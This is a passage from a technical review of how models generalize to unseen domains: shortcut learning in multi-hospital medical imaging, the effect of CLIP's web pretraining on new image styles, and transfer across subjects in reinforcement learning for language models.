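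The effect of adding one hospital's records depended on which two hospitals were involved. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences in age, race, sex and death rates didn't significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would perform at another.

They therefore propose a rule based on how easily a classifier can tell two hospitals apart. They train the classifier on records from a candidate hospital $H$ and the target hospital, and then average its output over the candidate's $n$ records:

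$$\text{score}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y) \in H} s(x, y)$$

Here $s(x, y)$ is the estimated probability that a record with features $x$ and outcome $y$ came from the candidate. The score is about 0.5 if the hospitals are very similar and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. The rule is to add the hospitals with the lowest scores.

At hospital 199, logistic regression trained only on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar hospitals lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same number of records from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842.

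The rule is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score's correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The LSTM at hospital 443 improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added, which fits a common belief that neural networks benefit more from extra data. A higher AUC didn't guarantee better results for every group of patients. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals lowered accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 75% to 50%, though Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused the drop.

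This rule requires records from the hospital where the model will be used, so it can't help with an unseen hospital. It also favours similar hospitals, but a developer preparing for an unknown hospital may need different ones.

### When each source supplies only one label

The shortcut is strongest when all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. A network can then reach an AUC of 1 on the pooled data by identifying only the source. Researchers trained many early COVID-19 detection networks on data of this kind, combining new collections of COVID-19 images with older collections of other chest X-rays.

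In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on COVID-19 images taken largely from figures in publications and non-COVID-19 images from the NIH. The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original sources, even though the Spanish collections came from the same region and research team.

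The researchers edited images to find out what the networks were using. In one test, they swapped the left and right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the image with the disease by a factor of about 280, a much larger change than they got by swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler networks lost as much performance, as did networks tested only on cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

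Methods that make features alike across sources can't repair such a dataset. Source and disease coincide, so removing everything that reveals the source would also remove everything that reveals the disease.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped X-rays to the lungs to remove text and markers. They trained one network on COVID-19 images from Germany and other pneumonia images from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on unseen sources, where it usually scored patients without COVID-19 higher than patients with it. When both classes of training images came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on seen sources and 0.63 on unseen ones.

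Neither result shows that networks trained on varied hospitals fail this badly, because the training data for each class came from only one source. With such data, it is impossible to tell whether a difference between the sources comes from the disease or the scanner.

Good performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the old and new sites, a network that relies on it as a shortcut can still perform well at the new one.

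Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found similar harm in breast cancer screening in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They started with exams from a Canadian screening programme and added abnormal cases, mostly cancers, from two outside collections. All the normal exams still came from the Canadian programme. The AUC on new Canadian exams fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, even though the network's features came from a model pretrained on mammograms.

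Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the fall to differences between the datasets, which a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly. The way they sampled training batches may also have contributed. Every batch had 20 abnormal exams, but the Canadian training data contained only about 100 abnormal exams, while each outside collection had more than 1,600 cases. Most of the abnormal exams in a batch therefore probably came from the outside collections, so the network would have trained less on Canadian ones.

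### Gains at new hospitals

Multi-site training has plenty of room to help. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), networks trained on a Spanish dataset lost about 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC when tested on two American ones.

Some studies do find that training on several sites improves results at new ones. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* finds that clinical models trained on several groups of patients could do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

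Data from additional sites can help even without labels. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a network learned features from unlabelled X-rays from two sites, and a linear classifier then learned to detect pneumonia from one site's labels. This raised the AUC at a held-out third site by about 0.095. Because the labels came from only one site, the classifier couldn't learn to use differences in prevalence between sites as a shortcut. Training the network to remove site information from its features made the site harder for a classifier to recognise, but didn't reliably improve the diagnosis.

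Other comparisons found little or no gain. *ActiTect*, a 2026 study, used movement recordings to screen for a sleep disorder and left out one dataset at a time from training. Models trained on several centres had about the same AUC on the outside datasets as a model trained on one centre. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the disorder, was slightly lower.

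Several encouraging results come from tests on hospitals that probably also supplied training data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) reports that training on all seven hospitals in the study raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average. But adding more data from community hospitals steadily worsened results at academic ones. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (2026) reports that pooled training also improved predictions of septic shock across American and European patients.

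A 2025 review of six radiology studies, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, attributes smaller drops in accuracy at new centres to training at several centres. In one of these studies, accuracy fell by only about 1.2%. However, the review based this conclusion on descriptions in the individual studies, and two of them also used harmonised imaging protocols. A smaller drop could therefore come from more similar images rather than more varied training data.

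### Patients, equipment and labels change together

When a model does worse at a new hospital, observational data usually can't show why. In the pneumonia study, the average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labeling was also looser at Mount Sinai, where Zech and colleagues counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Their experiment with equal prevalence removed only one of the differences between the training hospitals.

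*SpurBreast* (2025) isolates the effect of equipment more directly. It provides breast MRI scans arranged so that the strength of the scanner's magnet predicts the label in training. Networks reached high accuracy on validation data with the same pattern but failed on test data without it. This shows that a network can exploit a difference in equipment, but not how often equipment predicts the label this strongly in ordinary hospital data.

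Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the hospital from the machine. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from one Spanish hospital and tested it at another, with equal numbers of patients with and without COVID-19 in every set:

| Machine at the second hospital | Loss of AUC |
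|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.098 |
| Different maker, same type of response to X-rays | 0.189 |
| Different maker, different type of response | 0.335 |

The network did no better than chance with the last machine. The same three radiologists' criteria applied to all the images, so differences in labelling are unlikely to explain much of this. But each machine had only 94 test images, from different patients, so the equipment may not explain all of the larger losses.

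Training on more hospitals can't solve the problem if the correct label depends on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models were developed on a database covering many institutions and had done well on other data from it, but they did much worse at one new hospital. Models trained on that hospital's data with the same method did very well. The paper notes that admission to intensive care depends on local beds, staff and rules, so two similar children could correctly get different labels at different hospitals. This is posterior drift unless the records also describe those local conditions.

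A model's poor result at one hospital may also have little to do with whether that hospital supplied training data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) tested 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most institutions, but the top-ranked one failed on some cases at institutions that had supplied training data and at others that had not.

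## Models pretrained on very large and varied data

The hospitals and image styles in the earlier tests were new to a network because researchers had left them out of its training data. Leaving a domain out is much harder when a program collected the dataset from the web. A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images may recognise a sketched horse because it learned features that don't depend on style, or because it trained on millions of sketches. Either would give a high score on PACS, but only features that don't depend on style would help with a kind of image that the web lacks.

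### CLIP and its accuracy on new styles

Most of the research on this question uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image network $f_I$ and a text network $f_T$, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP trains on images with their captions, so that the numbers for an image become similar to those for its own caption and different from those for other captions. To classify an image $x$, we write a caption $t_c$ for every class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

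$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \frac{\langle f_I(x),\, f_T(t_c)\rangle}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t_c)\|}$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images. CLIP averaged 97.0% accuracy over the four PACS styles without training on any PACS image. The pooled ResNet-50 in DomainBed averaged 85.7%, although for each style it had trained on the other three. On the six styles of DomainNet, CLIP reached 59.5% and the ResNet-50 41.2%. The two networks also have different designs, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole difference.

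A better network usually does better on every test set, so researchers also measure effective robustness, which was unusually high for CLIP. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy we would expect from a network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score. For example, if networks trained on ImageNet usually score 30% on sketches when they score 70% on ImageNet, a network that scores 50% on sketches and 70% on ImageNet has an effective robustness of 20 percentage points.

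*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies of where this robustness comes from. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced it to the distribution of CLIP's training data, and found that the number of images, the captions and the training objective had little effect. Networks with different designs and objectives had similar effective robustness if they had trained on the same data. This didn't settle which property of the data mattered. The photographs might have been varied enough to teach general features, or the data might have included the test styles.

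Nguyen and colleagues, also in 2022, combined training data from several web sources. The effective robustness of the resulting models fell between that of models trained on each source alone. Adding a web source can therefore make a model less robust than training on the best source alone, even though it makes the data more varied. Each source already contained many styles, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a style is missing altogether.

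### Removing a style from the training data

In a study from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed the web images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. This seemed to show that CLIP could handle new styles. But a sketch of a dog can help a network learn to read sketches of horses without being a near-copy of any test image. When the researchers later checked the reduced training set, they found that at least 11 million renditions remained in it. (Renditions are sketches, paintings, clip art and other images with flat or simplified textures.)

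For the 2024 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style of image, renditions, from the training data. They started from a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which has about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. They then built a set of 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs and another of 16 million that were almost certainly renditions.

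They trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, first in their original form and then after the researchers had removed test images that belonged to the other category:

| Training images | Photographs, original | Renditions, original | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
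| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on the cleaned renditions was less than half of what training on random web images gave, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. These results allow the same kind of fair comparison as the wheat study, in which about half of the raw gap remained. The model trained only on photographs scores 21.9 points lower on cleaned renditions than on cleaned photographs. On the same renditions, it scores 23.0 points lower than the model trained with 13 million renditions. The missing style therefore accounts for essentially all of the 21.9-point gap.

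The photograph set also lacks the ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which make up at least a quarter of the random web images. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the sets with 13 and 16 million renditions lack them too, and the models trained on those sets did as well as the one trained on random images. It is harder to rule out that the renditions show the objects in the test sets more often, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appear in each set.

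The models are small by current standards, but the result changed little with training set size. For training sets of 4 to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most cleaned rendition sets as a model trained on random web images. Larger training sets raised both models' scores but did not close the gap.

CLIP learns something about renditions from photographs. The model trained on photographs reached 17.8% accuracy on test sets with between 200 and about 1,000 classes, where guessing would give less than 1%. When the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Still, adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. This matches the calculation for Colored MNIST, in which one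 training domain of the right kind helped more than a hundred ordinary ones.

### Whether special methods still help

Pretraining on web data prepares a network well for many domains. Methods for domain generalization could therefore be unnecessary, or they might help only with images that pretraining already covers. Teterwak and colleagues tested these possibilities by sorting the test images of the five DomainBed datasets that are not versions of MNIST.

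The researchers first looked up each test image's closest match in LAION-400M. The similarity of that match only weakly predicted accuracy after training. For example, a web image of a lipstick doesn't help much if its caption is about a party. The alignment score was a better predictor. It is the cosine similarity between an image and the caption for its correct label, measured before any further training. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring images, many of which had wrong labels, and the few highest-scoring ones, which often had the object's name written on them. They called the remaining images well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and poorly aligned if they scored below it.

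Each method then trained CLIP on all but one domain of a dataset, without sorting the training images. CLIPood, like MIRO, keeps the network close to its pretrained state. The method combined with MIRO in the table averages weights, as SWAD does. The network in the last row also trained on images from the test domain.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
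| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% | 72.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary pooled training lowered CLIP's accuracy on unseen domains in four of the five datasets. On PACS, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2%. It rose only on Terra Incognita, the wildlife camera dataset, from 33.2% to 39.0%. Changing the pretrained features probably caused the losses, since Zhu and colleagues kept the features of a larger CLIP network fixed and reached 98.6% on PACS with a linear classifier.

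The best methods therefore improve on pooled training by about 14 points on well-aligned images and 10 points on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the network learned in pretraining and fail to learn new general features from the training domains. Compared with CLIP without further training, however, CLIPood gains 0.5 points on well-aligned images and 7.4 points on poorly aligned ones when Terra Incognita is left out. On the four remaining datasets, almost all the benefit of training on the other domains was on images where pretraining was weak.

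Some of the 7.4 points may come from how the images were sorted. The poorly aligned images are those whose correct labels this particular CLIP model scored low, so almost any change to the model would tend to raise accuracy on them. These images are also harder. Even the network trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on them, often because the labelled object filled only a small part of the picture. The methods seem to recover part of the loss on images that pretraining covers badly, but to leave most of it on the hardest dataset, Terra Incognita. On its poorly aligned images, the best method reached 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for training that included the test camera.

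### Language models: train on two subjects, test on the third

For language models, a domain is usually a subject with its own kind of answer, such as mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. With $M$ domains, as in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), the goal is to find the model $\pi$ with the highest weighted average reward:

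$$\max_{\pi}\; \big[\, w_1 R_1(\pi) + \dots + w_M R_M(\pi) \,\big]$$

Here $R_m(\pi)$ is the model's average reward on problems from domain $m$, where a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. The weight $w_m$ is the share of training problems from that domain. This is pooled training with rewards in place of losses, and a domain left out of training has a weight of zero.

The usual algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for the same problem from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

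Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and puzzles. Training on every pair of domains gave three leave-one-domain-out tests:

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on one other domain | Trained on both others | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.5% | 29.5% (puzzles), 19.2% (code) | 32.1% | 47.5% |
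| Code | 67.5% | 64.2% (mathematics), 71.4% (puzzles) | 44.9% | 74.0% |
| Puzzles | 9.1% | 22.4% (mathematics), 22.6% (code) | 25.3% | 62.0% |

When models were trained on two of the three domains and tested on the third, mathematics and puzzles improved by 38% and 31% of the gain from training on the test domain itself, but code fell by 22.6 points. Training on mathematics alone or puzzles alone had done little harm to code, so the results for single domains didn't predict the result for the pair. Judging from the averages, the code score was about 74% when training included all three domains.

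It isn't clear how much of the gain on puzzles comes from better reasoning. Some of it probably comes from learning to give answers in a form that the checking program accepts. On one of the two puzzle tests, training on code raised the model's score from 0.3% to 31.2%, but the version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had tuned to follow instructions already scored 31.5% without this training. On the other test, training on code lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 13.9%.

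The prompt format can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a model on one kind of puzzle and tested it on short programming problems with three prompt templates. It scored 51.8% with the template used in training, 64.4% with the standard Qwen template and 3.0% with a plain one. A drop of 22.6 points on code could therefore reflect a loss of programming skill, a tendency to answer in the wrong format, or both.

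### Which subjects gain from the others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The model improved at mathematics, code and science when it trained on other domains, but it improved little at logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output) unless it trained on them directly. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

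Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science benefited because the pretraining data contained a lot of them, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out skills already present. This resembles the findings on CLIP. However, the domains that gained least also contained some of the hardest tasks, and even within mathematics and code, the harder tests gained less from training on other domains. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish the effect of low exposure from that of high difficulty.

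They tested single domains and the mixture of all six, but no mixture with one domain left out. Their final models, Guru-7B and Guru-32B, come closer to such a test. They trained on all six domains, and the researchers compared them with models trained mainly on mathematics or science. On two benchmarks outside the six domains, the results were:

| Model | Training data | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mixed tasks (LiveBench) |
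|---|---|---|---|
| Guru-7B | Six domains | 35.8% | 18.6% |
| General Reasoner 7B | Mainly science and mathematics | 39.6% | 19.8% |
| SimpleRL 7B | Mathematics | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Guru-32B | Six domains | 55.5% | 34.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | Mathematics | 55.3% | 28.3% |

Over all 17 benchmarks, Guru-7B averaged 7.9 points more than its best rival, but on these two benchmarks it did slightly worse than General Reasoner. The 32-billion-parameter version had a clear advantage only on LiveBench. Training on six domains therefore mostly improved accuracy on those same six. The clearest case is a type of logic puzzle that Guru had trained on, where Guru-32B scored 45.2% and the two mathematics models of the same size scored about 1% or less. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in more than their number of training domains.

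Making the training problems harder can also narrow what a model learns. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, its score rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on a mathematics competition but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of basic programming.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains of the reinforcement learning data and fell by 3.2 points in others. The changes varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1 points on code and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while a small mathematics model gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere.

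To remove other differences between the models, Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each from mathematics, code and subjects that depend on knowledge. Mathematics and code helped each other, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects helped with mathematics and code. Li and colleagues found instead that mathematics training lowered coding scores. The two groups used different starting models and tests, and the starting model can matter a great deal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on code lowered most other scores for the basic Qwen model but raised most of them for the version tuned to follow instructions.

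### Results from 2026

In more recent experiments, which cover more kinds of tasks, transfer also depends on the pair of domains. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to negotiate in six settings, two of which involved haggling over a price. Training on one of these two raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the opposite direction raised the first one's score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on scheduling meetings caused large drops in the scores for one of the price settings and for job interviews.

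*Gym-V* (2026), a set of visual tasks, gives a reason for such drops. Training can teach a model a default strategy that works in one domain and is wrong in another. This is a new form of domain-specific signal, in which the model relies on a habit of action that the training domain rewarded. Training on geometry tasks transferred least, with total gains of 17.1 points across the other categories, compared with 33.1 for training on cognition tasks. It also lowered scores in some categories.

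In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a model separately on each of four domains and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the other three. In nine of the twelve cases, this minimum was higher than the original model's accuracy. Writing SQL database queries was the most isolated domain. These bounds are much tighter than bounds based on the number of training domains, but each requires labelled problems from the domain being tested, so it can't guarantee accuracy in advance.

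Even collections of problems from the same subject can behave like separate domains. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), standard GRPO improved Qwen3-4B on the collection of programming problems it trained on, but the gains mostly did not carry over to other collections. Methods that learn mostly from failed programs kept clear gains on the others. One likely reason is that failures are a more reliable signal, because a program that fails a correct test is certainly wrong, while one that passes every test may still be wrong.

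*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same model. Training it to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements also improved its accuracy on four standard mathematics benchmarks. On the counterexample task itself, the share of successes in real analysis rose from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field supplied only 6.7% of the training problems.

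A model can learn several strategies that give the right answers in training, but only some of them may work elsewhere. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) examines this with artificial tasks in which the test problems use functions absent from training, longer inputs and more required solutions. Changing which strategy the model learned significantly improved its results on those problems. As with colour and shape, two strategies can both earn the training reward, so the reward doesn't favour one over the other.

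The training method also affects how well models do on other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning did well on other tasks, while models trained to imitate written solutions often lost skills they had before. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models throughout training and found that imitation first improved reasoning on unfamiliar problems and then damaged it. Reinforcement learning afterwards mainly restored the ability lost during the later part of imitation training. Some of the apparent transfer from reinforcement learning may therefore be recovery of ability the model had already gained.

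Two further studies report milder conflicts between domains. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and agent tasks. It found little interference, and the domains with the most reasoning helped each other. All five domains were in training, however, so the result shows how domains combine but doesn't measure accuracy on a new one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared types of training data using a fixed number of prompts. Training on open-ended conversation, with a learned model judging the responses, brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning but helped conversation much less.

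### When the training data are secret

In all these language experiments, a domain is "unseen" only in the last stage of training. The researchers know which problems they used for reinforcement learning, but their starting models had already trained on huge text collections that the developers haven't published. Qwen2.5 had certainly trained on mathematics and code before researchers left either out of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues' explanation that exposure in pretraining decides which domains gain is plausible, but testing it properly would require knowing how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

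Mayilvahanan and colleagues could run that kind of test on CLIP because LAION is public and they had the resources to train about 28 models from scratch. No one outside the company that developed a commercial language model can run such a test on it. Outsiders often don't know what data the developer used for reinforcement learning either, so Hu and colleagues had to restrict their study to models whose developers had disclosed it, which excluded the strongest commercial ones. If a model with undisclosed training data does well on legal questions, an outsider can't tell whether reasoning carried over from other subjects or whether the developer trained it on legal questions.

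Writing new test questions ensures that the model hasn't memorised the answers, but the questions may still resemble its training data. A new sketch shares its style with earlier sketches, and a new contract question resembles thousands of old ones. The 2023 study of CLIP had this flaw because it removed near-copies of test images but kept other images in the same style. An alignment score can measure how well a model handles an image before further training, but not whether it learned this from similar images or from different ones.

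A developer who knows where a model will be used and can test it there does not need to know whether it trained on that domain. If CLIP names 97% of the pictures in PACS correctly, someone who needs to sort sketches can use it, whether or not it trained on sketches. Adding the new domain to the training data is also a legitimate way to deal with it, and for styles that are common on the web, this has worked far better than any method in DomainBed.

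The reply fails when someone uses the score to predict accuracy in another domain. A 97% score on sketches after training on sketches is no evidence of accuracy on images from a new scanner or wildlife camera. With CLIPood, CLIP reached 96.8% on PACS but only 58.5% on Terra Incognita, while training that included the test camera reached 92.4% on Terra Incognita. This last figure may be too high for a fair comparison, since the training and test images share the camera's background. Teterwak and colleagues expect that there will always be specialised domains where large pretrained models fail. A web collection also can't include images from equipment that doesn't exist yet.

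In such cases, the developer needs to test the model on the new domain. If the test uses 400 labelled images chosen at random from a new hospital, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is at most about five percentage points, whatever the pretraining data contained.
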